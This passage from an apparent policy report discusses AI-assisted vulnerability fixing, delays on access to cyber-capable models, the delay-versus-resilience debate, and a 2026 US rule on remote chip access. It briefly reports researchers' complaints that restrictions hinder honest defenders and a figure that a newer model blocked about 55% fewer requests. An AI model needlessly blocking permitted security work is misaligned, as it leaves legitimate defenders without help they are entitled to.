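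Some smaller cases have confirmed repairs. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software. The manufacturer released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. OpenAI also spent $1.2 million finding 948 possible flaws in the Linux kernel and preparing patches, or about $1,300 per possible flaw.

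Anthropic expects the main limit on fixing flaws to become the time people have to check and repair them. If the pilot's participants could fix 20,000 flaws a month (an invented figure), they would need six and a half months to clear their list. A four-month delay would leave more than a third of the list unfixed, while a ten-month delay would give them time to finish and users time to install the updates. A few months would probably help less in biology, since developing a new vaccine or treatment usually takes much longer than repairing a program.

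### Delay or resilience

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues for using such delays to give trusted defenders the best models before attackers use similar ones at scale. It accepts that these capabilities will spread, so on this view a restriction can be worthwhile even if it is certain to fail eventually.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policies to stop capabilities from spreading are hard to enforce, become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and leave everyone exposed if a few barriers fail. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse no matter who has the models, for example by securing software and improving the defences that attackers meet later on.

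Both sides want defenders to have time to fix software, so a delay helps either strategy. They disagree more about the drawbacks of restricting access to get that delay. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A hospital's security team that can't get approval loses the extra months that the restriction was supposed to give it to fix its software.

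The critics' argument also gets stronger with time, because once an open-weight model can do the same things, attackers no longer need Mythos and the restriction mainly inconveniences honest users. A developer that values delay should give access to as many defenders as possible early on, then relax the restriction when comparable open models appear. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. It has expanded its vetting programme, and in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1.

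### The US export rule of November 2026

The US government has shifted its attention from model weights to chips. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The control exempted open-weight models and any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

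In mid-November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It removes the control on weights along with the rest of the 2025 framework (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The government had never enforced that framework, so the practical change is small, but guarding the weights is now left more clearly to developers.

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or certain other countries remote use of more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre has already installed (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). It also applies when a company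 elsewhere rents chips to train models for a Chinese customer, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Computing power still limits a company that distills a model, because reinforcement learning and serving users both take many chips, even if the teacher's answers were cheap. A limit of 750 chips would slow some stages of training much more than others. Judging by DeepSeek's quoted costs, and at 2 dollars per GPU hour, the final training run for V3 would take about five months on 750 chips, while turning V3 into R1 would take eight days. The limit should therefore hinder a company that trains its own large base model much more than one that distills into a model it can download.
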